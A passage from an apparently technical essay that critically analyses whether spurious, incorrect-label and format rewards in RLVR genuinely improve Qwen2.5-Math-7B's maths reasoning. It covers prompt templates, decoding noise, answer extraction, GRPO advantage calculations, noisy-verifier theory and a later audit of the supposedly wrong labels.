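| Template from DeepSeek-R1, with tags for reasoning and answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own template, asking for steps and a boxed answer | 50.6% | 38.6% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% | 22.5% | 23.8% |
| Nothing | 69.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% |

The 50.6% with Qwen's own template is close to the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues started from, so their low starting score is about what the model gets when researchers follow Qwen's instructions and use greedy decoding, rather than the result of a mistake.

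Liu and colleagues think that Alibaba trained the model on questions and answers joined into continuous text, so a question alone already prompts an answer. They separately gave base models 500 MATH training questions with no template and had another language model judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. If the explanation is right, it is not quite accurate to call these models "untrained", because they already behave much like models that have learned to answer questions from examples.

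The zero in the first row matters more for training experiments. Liu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched template can destroy a model's reasoning ability, which reinforcement learning then rebuilds. Training that started from the DeepSeek-R1 template could show a gain of more than 60 points just by returning the model to the score it had without a template. Qwen's own template causes the same problem, but much less severely.

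Worked examples do not reliably fix the problem either. Compared with Qwen's template, they raised the MATH-500 score by 11 points but lowered the AMC score by 16, and the average across the five tests fell slightly. On some tests, a few-shot baseline would therefore make the untrained model look worse and the gain from training look larger, although using one is still reasonable advice.

The strangest result is still from the meaningless Latin prompt in *Spurious Rewards*. With that prompt, the model scored 68.8% on MATH-500, which is 19.4 points above its score with the default prompt and nearly what Liu and colleagues got with no template. Shao and colleagues report that the Latin prompt beat every serious prompt they compared it with, including those from SimpleRL-Zoo and *A Sober Look*. A prompt that makes the model start in Python also helps, though less.

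The Latin prompt did more than repair the measurement, at least in the narrow sense. The small rise in parsable responses would have added only 3 points by itself. The other 16 came from a rise in accuracy among parsable answers, from about 63% to about 82%. The model was solving more of the problems, and nobody has explained well why. Perhaps the Latin works mainly by replacing the default instructions, which would also explain why it scores about the same as no template.

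The result still strengthens the critique, because it sets a higher baseline that requires no training. Against 68.8%, the final gains shrink to 9.7 points for ground truth, 4.7 for incorrect labels and 2.0 for random rewards, while the model trained on format rewards ends 5.6 points below the baseline. However, the comparison is biased against training, because Shao and colleagues singled out the Latin prompt for its high score on this same test, while the trained models' scores come from the default prompt. The 4.7-point gain for incorrect labels is best taken as a pessimistic estimate, and with 500 questions it is not much larger than the uncertainty.

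Shao and colleagues report in their full paper, which came out two weeks after the essay, that their findings hold across several prompts. This answers the suspicion that the gains depended on one prompt, but it doesn't settle whether a model trained on wrong labels beats the untrained model when each uses its own best prompt.

### Decoding, seeds and small tests

Decoding may account for as much of the dispute as prompts do. Xin and colleagues' greedy and sampled scores for the untrained model differ by 11 points, which covers most of the gap between 49.4% and 64.3%. One likely reason is that a base model decoded greedily can easily fall into a loop and never finish its answer. If so, training that prevents loops would raise the measured accuracy.

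Hochlehnert and colleagues tested how much such choices matter for nine reasoning models. They varied one factor at a time and found these effects:

- **Random seed.** Over 20 runs with nothing else changed, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023.
- **Temperature and top-p.** Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 moved a model's score by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which cuts off improbable tokens, moved it by up to 8.
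- **Hardware.** The same model's score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between five computer clusters.
- **Evaluation software.** Two standard programs gave one model the same AIME score, 26.6%, but gave another 22.2% and 17.7%.
- **Output length.** Low limits cut off long solutions and reduced accuracy.

Scores vary most between runs on the small tests, AIME and the 40-question AMC set. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running such tests at least ten times and reporting the spread next to the average. They also advise choosing the temperature and top-p separately for each model, because a setting that suits one model can lower another's score.

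This noise is a poor explanation for the gains on MATH-500. Over three runs, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points there, and the three models trained on correct answers had standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.8 points, which is too little variation to produce a 9-point lead. The 1.5-billion-parameter version had a standard deviation of 5.5 points on the same test, so single runs of that model are less reliable.

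On AIME 2024, the untrained 7B model's score had a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs. Shao and colleagues averaged over eight attempts, which should reduce it to about 1.3. Their 10-point gains from format-only and incorrect-label rewards are therefore probably real for those 30 questions. Repeating the same questions can't show whether the gains would hold on another 30.

### Reading the same outputs twice

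To isolate the contribution of answer extraction, saved responses have to be rescored, as Lyu did, because changing the prompt or the temperature produces new ones. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) also rescored saved responses in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*. They trained small instruction-following models on GSM8K with a reward that required a correct answer in a set format. The prompt asked the model to write its final answer after four hash signs.

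They then scored each saved response with two readers. The strict reader accepts only a number after the hash signs. The lenient reader takes that number if there is one and otherwise the last number in the response. Let γ be the lenient score minus the strict score. The strict gain then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{strict}} = (\gamma_{\text{before}} - \gamma_{\text{after}}) + \Delta_{\text{lenient}}$$

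The part in brackets is how much training narrowed the gap between the readers, and the last term is the gain that remains when the format hardly matters.

| Model and prompt | Strict score before | Strict score after | Closing the gap | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, default | 11.1% | 75.4% | +59.7 | +4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one worked example | 55.5% | 72.3% | +13.1 | +3.6 |
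| SmolLM2-1.7B, default | 10.2% | 41.5% | +26.2 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, one worked example | 39.7% | 43.5% | +2.4 | +1.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B, default | 65.6% | 85.4% | +15.8 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, default | 77.7% | 91.6% | +14.1 | −0.2 |

The small Qwen model's results clearly support the critique. Adding a single example to the prompt raised its score from 11.1% to 55.5% without training, and most of its apparent 64-point gain from reinforcement learning disappeared. Under lenient scoring, the gain barely changed, from 4.6 to 3.6 points. Lenient scoring is therefore well suited to a disputed comparison for this model, because the measured gain depends little on which prompt the researchers choose.

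It would be a mistake to apply these proportions to *Spurious Rewards*, because they come from models that were already instruction-tuned and were tested on easy problems with an unusual answer format. On MATH-500, Lyu found almost no gain from the position of the answer.

Lenient readers can also be wrong, because the last number in a response may be left over from an intermediate step. Chang and colleagues therefore had people judge what the model's final answer was. In all three settings they checked this way, the strict reader overstated the gain in correct answers, though they do not rule out some real improvement.

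The choice of answer extractor can determine whether there is a measured gain at all. On one set of saved answers to multiple-choice science questions, Lyu found that the measured effect of training was +30.6, +1.0 or −1.8 points, depending on the public extractor used. Lyu's own extractor gave +9.8, which is probably too high because it missed some of the base model's answers. Across all of Lyu's combinations of model pair, test and prompt, the highest and lowest gains from the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points, about as large as the disagreement over the starting score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

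Unfair scoring can also lower the trained model's score. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B put an answer after the hash signs in 95% of responses when asked to. Chang and colleagues then trained it to box its answers and asked for hash signs again. In four of five runs, compliance fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, mostly because the model kept boxing. In the fifth, which differed only in its random seed, compliance rose slightly. Anyone who rescored Shao and colleagues' models with a new prompt and a strict reader could therefore wrongly conclude that the gain had vanished.

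Another way to level the comparison is to let the base model practise. Lyu describes work by Wang and Heckel, who gave every model, including the base models, a round of reinforcement learning on the test's format and style before scoring it. The gap between the base models and versions with earlier training, including SimpleRL-Zoo, then largely disappeared. This supports the view that much of what training adds is familiarity with the test. But practice changes the model's parameters, so the result doesn't show that better settings alone would have closed the gap.

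### A test that would settle it

The experiment that would separate a repaired measurement from better solving is not especially difficult. It needs the untrained model and the models trained with each reward, preferably from several training runs and from both step 150 and step 300, since the format result changes so much between them. Then:

1. Give every model the same prompts: Qwen's default, no template, and a few worked examples. Pick each model's best prompt on separate questions, so that nobody chooses it by its score on the final test.
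2. Use the same generous length limit for all of them, and tune the temperature for the untrained model as carefully as for the trained ones.
3. Repeat the evaluation with several seeds, at least ten on AIME and AMC.
4. Save every response and score it with both a strict and a lenient reader. Have people check a sample of the responses on which the two disagree.
5. Compare the models question by question.

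If a trained model's lead over the original disappears when the lenient reader scores their answers to the default prompt, training mainly taught the model where to put its answers. If the lead disappears only when the original is given its best prompt, training changed how the model solves problems, but only in a way that a prompt could have matched. A lead that remains in both comparisons would mean that the trained model solves problems the original could not solve with any of the prompts tested.

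Based on the existing numbers, the format model from step 300 would probably lose its lead, and the incorrect-label model would probably keep a lead of perhaps 5 to 9 points. If two models' results differ on a fifth of the MATH-500 questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 2 points, so a 9-point lead would be clear but a 5-point lead would be only moderately convincing. More seeds would help little, because most of that uncertainty comes from having only 500 questions.

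## What it means to reward an incorrect label

The incorrect-label reward is harder to explain than the format reward because it depends on the answer, and a correct answer receives no reward. The term "wrong reward" adds to the confusion because it covers several training signals that affect a model differently.

### Four kinds of wrong reward

Shao and colleagues rewarded the model for giving its own most common answer on questions where they judged that answer wrong. The model therefore earns the reward fairly often. The reward correlates negatively with correctness but positively with giving a readable answer at all.

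A model rarely earns reward when the labels are random numbers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) describes labels drawn at random from the integers 1 to 1,000. Each response then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching its label, so at least 98% of groups of 16 responses contain no match and contribute nothing to the update. Within that range, correct and incorrect integers are equally likely to match, so the reward has almost no correlation with correctness.

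With random labels, GRPO slightly favours unusual answers. Suppose that 14 of 16 rollouts answer 7, one answers 12 and one answers 30, and that each of these three numbers is equally likely to be the label. Averaged over the three possible labels, each 7 gets an advantage of −0.05, while the 12 and the 30 get +0.32 each. This bias is harmful if a model's common answers are right more often than its rare ones, which may partly explain why Zhu and Kang's model scored below the untrained model after training on random labels.

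Other researchers start with a correct reward and flip it with probability p. With p = 0.4, a correct response earns the reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. The reward is less reliable, but it still correlates positively with correctness as long as p is below 0.5.

The most extreme version rewards every response except a correct one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) calls this an inverted reward and defines it as 1 minus the correct reward. On a hard question, nearly every response receives it. Its correlation with correctness is −1, and a response can receive it without giving an answer, for example by continuing until it hits the length limit.

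### How the labels were built

Shao and colleagues took the most common of the model's 64 answers to each question and kept only the questions where that answer disagreed with the reference. Zhu and Kang later removed 16.4% of these questions, leaving 12,769, so the original set must have had about 15,300.

This procedure selects questions the model finds hard. When the label is wrong, the correct answer appeared no more often than the label among the 64 samples, and probably often much less. The reward therefore had relatively little correct behaviour to suppress.

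The "incorrect" set also includes right answers that the checker wrongly rejected. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 600 of 1,000 questions, and the checker rejects 60 of those 600 because the reference is incomplete or the answer is written differently. The set then contains 400 wrong labels and 60 right ones, so a 10% error rate on right answers makes 13% of the set's labels right. This share rises as the model improves, because the set contains fewer wrong labels.

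### One group of 16

Suppose the model samples 16 rollouts for one of these questions. Six match the wrong label, two are correct, and eight have no extractable answer. The mean reward is 6/16 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} = +1.29 \quad\text{for a match}, \qquad \frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} = -0.77 \quad\text{for everything else.}$$

The two correct rollouts get an advantage of −0.77, the same as the eight that never gave a readable answer. But the average advantage of all eight rollouts with an extractable answer is (6 × 1.29 − 2 × 0.77)/8 = +0.77, compared with −0.77 for those without one. The update therefore pushes the model towards finishing its solutions, but also towards the wrong answer to this question.

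The other wrong rewards give quite different results for the same group. The table shows how often responses receive each reward, and the reward's covariance with being marked correct and with having an extractable answer. The figures for random labels and flipped rewards are averaged over the random draws.

| What earns the reward | Share rewarded | Covariance with correctness | Covariance with extractability |
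|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer, for comparison | 12.5% | +0.109 | +0.063 |
| The model's common wrong answer | 37.5% | −0.047 | +0.188 |
| A random integer from 1 to 1,000 | under 0.1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| A correct answer, with 40% of rewards flipped | 42.5% | +0.022 | +0.013 |
| Anything except the correct answer | 87.5% | −0.109 | −0.063 |

In this group, rewarding the wrong label reinforces extractable answers three times as strongly as rewarding the correct label, because the model's answers match the wrong label three times as often. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces this ratio to about two. The inverted reward instead reinforces answers that can't be extracted. Both the wrong-label and inverted rewards penalize correct answers, but results for one are poor evidence about the other because they have opposite effects on extractability.

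### Why accuracy should fall on the training questions

Let w be 1 if a response matches the wrong label and 0 if not. A response that matches the wrong label is never marked correct, so w times m is always zero. The covariance identity then gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, m) = \mathbb{E}[wm] - \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[m] = -P(w)\,P(m)$$

Rewarding an incorrect label should lower the model's accuracy on the training question if the model sometimes gives that label and sometimes answers correctly. Accuracy should fall slowly if correct answers are rare, and it cannot fall if the model never solves the question.

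A gain on test questions must therefore have another source, and one possible source is transfer. The habit of finishing and boxing an answer is useful on every question, but a preference for a particular wrong answer doesn't help on other questions. If only the habit transfers, the model's test score can rise while its accuracy on the training questions falls.

The other possibility is that some supposedly wrong labels are actually right. Matching such a label is the same as being correct, so the covariance becomes P(w)(1 − P(w)). With 6 matches in 16, that is +0.234, five times the size of the −0.047 on a question whose label really is wrong. One question with a right label would therefore cancel out five with wrong labels, and the average push on accuracy would turn positive once more than a sixth of the labels were right. Zhu and Kang's audit put the share at 16% or more, which is close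 to the break-even point only by coincidence, because the group here is invented.

### Two hypotheses from the original paper

Shao and colleagues proposed two ways wrong labels could help. One is that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reward goes to mostly sound reasoning. The other is that incorrect labels work somewhat like a format reward, because a response has to contain an extractable answer before it can match the label.

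How close a wrong answer is to the correct one is a poor measure of the reasoning behind it. On the question about the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), a model that misreads −6 as 6 gets 3√5, or about 6.7, instead of 3√13, or about 10.8. The answer is far off, but the solution uses the right formula and makes only one mistake. A guess of 11 would be much closer but involve no reasoning. The hypothesis makes more sense as a claim about how many steps a rewarded solution gets right.

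In that form it is plausible, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If 3√5 is the label, the six matching rollouts get +1.29 for the sound steps as well as for the misread sign. The two correct rollouts contain the same sound steps and get −0.77. The shared steps average +0.77 over all eight rollouts, and training pushes the model in the wrong direction only at the step where the solutions differ.

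If rewarding incorrect labels helped much by reinforcing sound reasoning steps, training on verified wrong labels should still beat rewarding only the boxed answer format. When Zhu and Kang retrained the model on such labels, it did no better than with a format reward. This result better fits the hypothesis that incorrect labels act like a format reward, or the possibility that the original labels were contaminated with correct ones.

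The format-like hypothesis also has a formula behind it. Let e be 1 if the answer is extractable. Every match is extractable, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, e) = P(w)\,\bigl(1 - P(e)\bigr)$$

On this hypothesis, training on truly wrong labels has a positive net effect until every response has an extractable answer. After that, the reward only favors the wrong answer, so a long run should eventually stop improving the model and might make it worse.

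Shao and colleagues add that matching a label takes "some degree of correct reasoning", which makes an incorrect-label reward stricter than a format reward. To match a specific wrong answer, the model generally has to work through the problem as it normally would. This could explain why their incorrect-label run kept its gain between steps 150 and 300 while the format run lost part of its gain.

Easier answer extraction can't fully explain their result, though, because the trained model scored higher than the untrained model could have with perfect extraction. Shao and colleagues also tried withholding each reward from responses containing Python. The format reward then stopped helping, while the incorrect-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500.

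Another possibility, not covered by either hypothesis, is that the reward teaches the model to settle on whatever answer it already favours, since the labels are its most common answers. The training questions were selected so that this answer is wrong, but on many test questions it is right, and a more decisive model would score higher on those. Zhu and Kang found something that looks like this, which they call a confirmation bias loop. On the wrong labels, they report a 149% higher average reward and a 9% drop in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. But their model gained no more than a model rewarded only for format, so greater decisiveness probably doesn't explain much of the test gain either.

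### Flipped rewards are a milder problem

Two weeks before *Spurious Rewards* appeared, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that reinforcement learning could tolerate very noisy rewards. When they flipped 40% of the rewards while training Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, its MATH-500 score rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% with clean rewards. When they instead rewarded typical reasoning phrases without checking any answers, the score still went above 70%. They suggest that even an output with a wrong answer may contain useful patterns of reasoning, an explanation similar to the near-miss hypothesis.

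The starting score of 5% is suspiciously low. Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same untrained model, so more than half of the 67-point gain could be performance the model could already reach with a better prompt. Comparing 72% with 75% is more informative because both models had the same starting point.

That small loss is less surprising than it sounds. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a noisy checker by two rates. The false-positive rate ρ₀ is the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward, and the false-negative rate ρ₁ is the chance that a correct answer does not. If these rates are the same for every response, the average reward for a response with true correctness m is

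$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid m] = (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,m + \rho_0$$

The constant ρ₀ at the end makes no difference, because GRPO uses only reward differences within a group. So the covariance with correctness is the clean value multiplied by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. With 40% flips, both rates are 0.4 and the factor is 0.2. The signal is weaker but still favors correct answers, and averaging over many rollouts removes much of the noise.

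Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of how RLVR usually goes wrong. A rule-based checker is deterministic, so if the label is wrong, it rejects the correct answer every time. Averaging over more rollouts then only gives the model more consistent evidence for the wrong answer. Their objection is right about incorrect labels, so the robustness that Lv and colleagues found does little to explain why Shao and colleagues' model improved.

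### When noise turns from slow to harmful

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where a noisy reward stops helping. Their answer depends on Youden's index J, the chance that a correct response earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. In the notation above, J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. For GRPO, the expected advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If p is the model's probability of giving a wrong answer and η the learning rate, then

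$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero during training. When J is zero, the share stays the same on average, and when J is negative, it rises toward one. The theory leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

When J is above zero, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the final result, which is where the title comes from. The slowdown can still be severe. Late in training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t² if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting errors by another factor of ten would take about three times as much training in the first case and ten times as much in the second.

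In the group of 16, no correct responses receive the incorrect-label reward and 6 of the 14 incorrect responses do, so J is 0 − 6/14 = −0.43. This is well inside the harmful range, and J moves closer to −1 as the model learns to give the label. Flipping 40% of correct rewards gives J = +0.2, so the two experiments often cited together as evidence of robustness are on opposite sides of the threshold.

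Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with synthetic noise in the reward. Scores on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Shao and colleagues, however, saw held-out scores rise with a reward whose J should be negative. Contaminated labels may be one reason for the difference. Another is probably transfer, since a model rewarded for failing programs can learn to write broken code on other problems too, while a wrong answer to one maths question doesn't carry over to the next.

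Rates alone do not determine how much damage noise does. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python tasks, each with three unit tests, and compared noise with different structures. In one version, they reversed every test result for a whole group of rollouts with probability p. A full reversal turns the advantages A into −A, so on average the model receives

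$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1 - 2p)A$$

The model scored 0.890 with clean rewards, and its average stayed within 0.01 of that up to 20% noise and within about 0.02 at 30%. It dropped substantially at 40% noise and above. These are averages over a few runs on 90 validation problems, and given the uncertainty, the loss at 20% noise could be almost 0.03.

Reversing the rewards of individual rollouts seems to do more damage than reversing those of whole groups. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with whole-group reversals, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. The score for individual reversals comes from only two runs, but there is good reason to expect the difference. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and one rollout in 16 is correct. Flipping each reward with 10% probability gives the 15 wrong rollouts an average of 1.5 rewards in total and the correct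 one 0.9. The correct rollout is still the most likely to earn a reward, but in many groups the largest advantages go to wrong answers.

Plesner and colleagues drew fresh noise each time a question came up in training, so most questions with reversed rewards in one pass through the data got correct rewards in the next. They point out that this does not represent a checker that consistently misjudges certain questions. A wrong label causes that kind of persistent error, because it stays wrong for the whole run.

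Cai and colleagues made the false-negative rate depend on how an answer was written: 5% for answers in the standard format and 45% for risky ones, such as decimals or answers without a box. The false-positive rate was 20% throughout. They used the text of each response to decide whether to flip its label, so identical responses to the same question always got the same verdict. J was positive for both kinds of answer (0.75 and 0.35), so the theory predicts slower learning. Instead, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over six maths tests fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6%, and its MATH-500 score fell from 47.5% to 40.7%. A positive J evidently does not guarantee improvement in a real model.

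They also proposed corrections that adjust the update using estimates of the error rates. The simplest replaces the reward r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

which equals the true reward on average. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. GRPO's normalisation would undo this completely, because subtracting a constant and dividing by another leaves the advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore fed the corrected values straight into the update. A second method, which needs only the false-negative rate, gives an accepted response a weight of ρ₁ and a rejected one a weight of ρ₁ − 1. In the test with format-dependent noise, the two methods raised the average to 31.2% and 31.9%. Some of that recovery may have come from bypassing the normalisation, since both methods did so.

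Zhu and Kang tried the second method on data in which half the labels were wrong. It did about as well as ordinary GRPO, and both scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training on clean data. The method requires ρ₀ + ρ₁ to be less than 1, but when a question has a wrong label, every correct answer is marked wrong, so the false-negative rate for that question is already 1. A dataset-wide average rate doesn't identify the mislabeled questions.

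## Whether the incorrect labels were wrong

Shao and colleagues counted a label as incorrect when a program failed to match it to the reference answer. Zhu and Kang read a random sample of 20 of these labels and found that 8 were correct. In an audit published in March 2026, they checked the whole set and retrained the same model on the labels that really were wrong.

### How correct answers got into the set

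Some questions have several valid answers, but the reference lists only one. For example, a question might ask for a value of k that makes x² + kx + 36 a perfect square, and both 12 and −12 work. If the reference is 12 and the model usually answers −12, then −12 enters the set as an incorrect label.

The other cause is failed equivalence checks, since a program sometimes can't recognise that two different strings express the same answer. Examples in the instructions that Zhu and Kang later wrote for an automated grader illustrate this. One pairs 4√2 with 5.656854249492381. In another, the question asks whether a certain fraction exists, the reference gives the fraction itself, 28/52, and the student answers "Yes".

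A strict teacher might still mark some of these labels wrong, for example a decimal where the question asked for simplest radical form. But training depends on which solutions earn the reward, and a label of 5.656854249492381 rewards solutions that got the mathematics right.

### Checking all the labels

Zhu and Kang checked the full set in four steps:

1. They asked GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, to list every valid answer to each question.
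2. If a question had more than one valid answer, they used math-verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions, to check the "incorrect" label against the longer list.
3. They had GPT-5 judge the labels that still looked wrong, to catch correct answers written in an unexpected form.
4. They read 100 random cases themselves, added any errors they found to the judge's instructions, and ran it again. After two rounds, a new sample of 100 contained no errors.

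Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the labels, or about 2,500, and kept 12,769. GPT-5 Pro found missing valid answers for 9.0% of the questions. Even if they removed the labels for all of those questions, the other 7.4 percentage points must come mainly from failed equivalence checks, so both causes were common.

The procedure tolerates counting a wrong label as correct much better than missing a correct one. If GPT-5 Pro lists a wrong answer as valid and a label matches it, the set loses a question but gains no correct labels. The 16.4% figure could therefore be somewhat too high without undermining the retraining. The judge's published instructions contain a mistake of this kind, since they say to accept 11 when the valid answers are 12 and −12.

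The 20 labels that Zhu and Kang read at the start suggest that the 16.4% figure is too low. If 16.4% of the labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. Either the sample was unlucky or the pipeline missed some correct labels. From the 100 error-free cases, Zhu and Kang calculate with 95% confidence that the judge is wrong at most 3% of the time, which would leave fewer than 400 correct labels among the 12,769. But that bound doesn't account for gaps in the judge's list of valid answers. A label could still be counted as incorrect if it matched a valid answer that GPT-5 Pro overlooked, so Zhu and Kang sensibly describe their figure as a minimum.

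### What a sixth of the labels can do

In the group of 16 described earlier, one correct label cancelled out about five wrong ones. The audit's shares allow a similar estimate for the whole set. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives the labelled answer half the time on questions whose label is correct. The covariance between the reward and being right is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest it can be. On questions whose label is wrong, suppose the model gives that label 40% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time, for a covariance of −0.4 × 0.1 = −0.04. With the shares from the audit, the average is

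$$0.164 \times 0.25 \;-\; 0.836 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 \;=\; 0.041 - 0.033 \;=\; +0.008$$

A set of labels can therefore push the model towards right answers on average even when five out of six are wrong. With these numbers, the average effect becomes positive once 13.8% of the labels are correct.

However, the average becomes negative, at −0.009, if the model gets the mislabelled questions right 15% of the time instead of 10%. Even at 10%, the average is small. Correct labels on every question would give 0.164 × 0.25 + 0.836 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.116, about 15 times as much. An average that small can't by itself explain how Shao and colleagues' model got more than four fifths of the gain from training on ground-truth labels.

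Contamination becomes a better explanation if a preference for particular wrong answers doesn't carry over to other questions. If the wrong labels did no harm on test questions, the correct ones would still supply 0.041 of the possible 0.116, or about a third. There were also about 2,500 correct labels, more than the number of questions that produced most of the gain in Xin and colleagues' model.

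This calculation must count every answer that is actually right, including those the program marks wrong. If the program couldn't match −12 to the reference when Shao and colleagues built the set, it will also reject a rollout that answers −12 when it grades against that reference. During training, a rollout that answers 12 earns nothing, although it is just as correct. Contaminated labels therefore reward only some of the right answers, which weakens the effect. The 0.25 figure is an upper limit that few of these labels would reach.

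### Retraining on labels that are wrong

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 verified wrong labels, and again on the reference answers to the same questions. This comparison is fairer than the original, which used different questions for the ground-truth and incorrect-label runs. They also trained the model with random integers as labels, and with a format reward for any response containing a box. They tested on MATH-500 and two years each of AIME and AMC, including AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which came out after the model's last update.

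| Model trained on | Compared with | Difference across the tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Verified wrong labels | Correct labels | 8.5 to 10.0 lower |
| Verified wrong labels | Format reward | About level, or 1.2 to 5.6 lower |
| Random integers | No training | 6.7 to 27.8 lower |

The comparison with the format reward is the most informative because it tests whether rewarding a specific wrong answer teaches the model anything beyond how to box its answer. Apparently it doesn't. Zhu and Kang conclude that training on pure noise teaches the output format and does not improve reasoning. The smallest gap, 1.2 points on MATH-500, is only six questions and doesn't mean much, but these results give no evidence that wrong labels do better than a format reward.

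The retraining results differ less from the original ones than they seem to. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the incorrect-label run was only about 2 points ahead of the format run at step 150, and its lead then grew mainly because the format run's score fell. In the retraining, the format run stabilised quickly and kept its score, so the incorrect-label run could not pull ahead in the same way.

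Zhu and Kang stopped the run that used random integers as labels after two passes through the data because the model was collapsing. Such labels can do harm even though they almost never match the model's answers. On average, at most about one question in a batch of 64 has any match, but a lone matching rollout gets an advantage of +3.87, and most of the update then consists of imitating one response that matched by chance. Standard optimisers also rescale small gradients, so a sparse signal does not necessarily mean small steps. Under GRPO, random labels also produce a bias towards unusual answers, which would add to the harm.

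Zhu and Kang also mixed correct and wrong labels in different proportions. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong labels rose, and even 20% to 30% measurably lowered it. With half the labels wrong, they tried five alternatives to plain GRPO, including methods with different clipping rules and methods that discard groups with equal rewards. None improved on GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. Natural errors had a similar effect. On BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, training on 600 original examples gave 5.7 to 12.1 points lower accuracy than training on the same examples after Zhu and Kang had corrected 372 of them.

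### Fewer solutions found in many attempts

With several attempts per question, the model trained on incorrect labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model, while the model trained on correct labels solved more. This is stronger evidence against incorrect labels than the single-attempt scores, because it suggests that training on them made the model less likely to find some correct answers.

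A model can lose in pass@k while holding steady or improving at one attempt. Suppose there are only two test questions, and before training the model solves them 10% and 60% of the time. Afterwards, it solves them 5% and 70% of the time. Its average at one attempt has risen from 35% to 37.5%. But with 16 attempts, its chance of solving the hard question at least once has fallen from 81% to 56%, while the easier one is practically certain both before and after. The average over the two falls from 91% to 78%. (These numbers are also invented.)

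Zhu and Kang explain the loss with their confirmation bias loop, in which the model becomes more confident in answers it already prefers. The 149% higher reward on wrong labels is weak evidence for the loop, because Shao and colleagues chose labels that were already the model's most common answers. The 9% lower entropy is better evidence, because the choice of labels doesn't guarantee it and a model with less varied output would do badly over many attempts.

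The model trained on wrong labels also wrote shorter responses on AIME, averaging 932 tokens compared with 1,343 for the model trained on correct labels. Zhu and Kang take this to mean that noisy rewards discourage complex reasoning. That may be right, but comparing two trained models doesn't show whether wrong labels shortened the responses or correct labels lengthened them.

### One attempt, two answers

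The original claim depends on whether a model trained on verified wrong labels still outperforms the untrained model when each gets a single attempt, and Zhu and Kang are inconsistent on this. In the main text, they say the trained model does worse only with more than one attempt, which implies that it does at least as well with one. In an appendix, they describe it as comparable to the untrained model on MATH-500 with one attempt, but worse on AIME and AMC for nearly every number of attempts. A few lines later, they write that noise might slightly improve greedy decoding.

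These statements may be compatible. With greedy decoding, a model gives practically the same response every time, so curves for many attempts have to come from sampling. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the untrained model also scored about 11 points higher on MATH-500 with sampling than with greedy decoding. A model trained on wrong labels could therefore score well above the untrained model when both use greedy decoding, but about the same when both use sampling. If so, the remaining gain from wrong labels comes largely from correcting the model's poor performance under greedy decoding, which fits the finding that a format reward works equally well.

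Some other figures also differ between the main text and the appendices. Responses shorten by at most 23.9% in one, but by 31% in the other, as calculated from the AIME averages. The loss on AIME is at most 10.0 points in one and 11.4 in the other. These differences are modest and could come from separate rounds of experiments, but they make it unwise to rely on any single figure.

### Differences between the two experiments

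The retraining was not an exact repeat of the original with cleaner labels.

| | Shao and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect-label set | About 15,300 questions, some labels correct | 12,769 questions, labels verified as wrong |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the main text, 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the appendix |
| Updates per batch of 64 questions | 8 | Apparently 1 |
| Length of run | 300 steps, about 1¼ passes through the set | 600 steps, 3 passes |
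| Attempts per AIME or AMC question | 8, averaged | 1, greedy |

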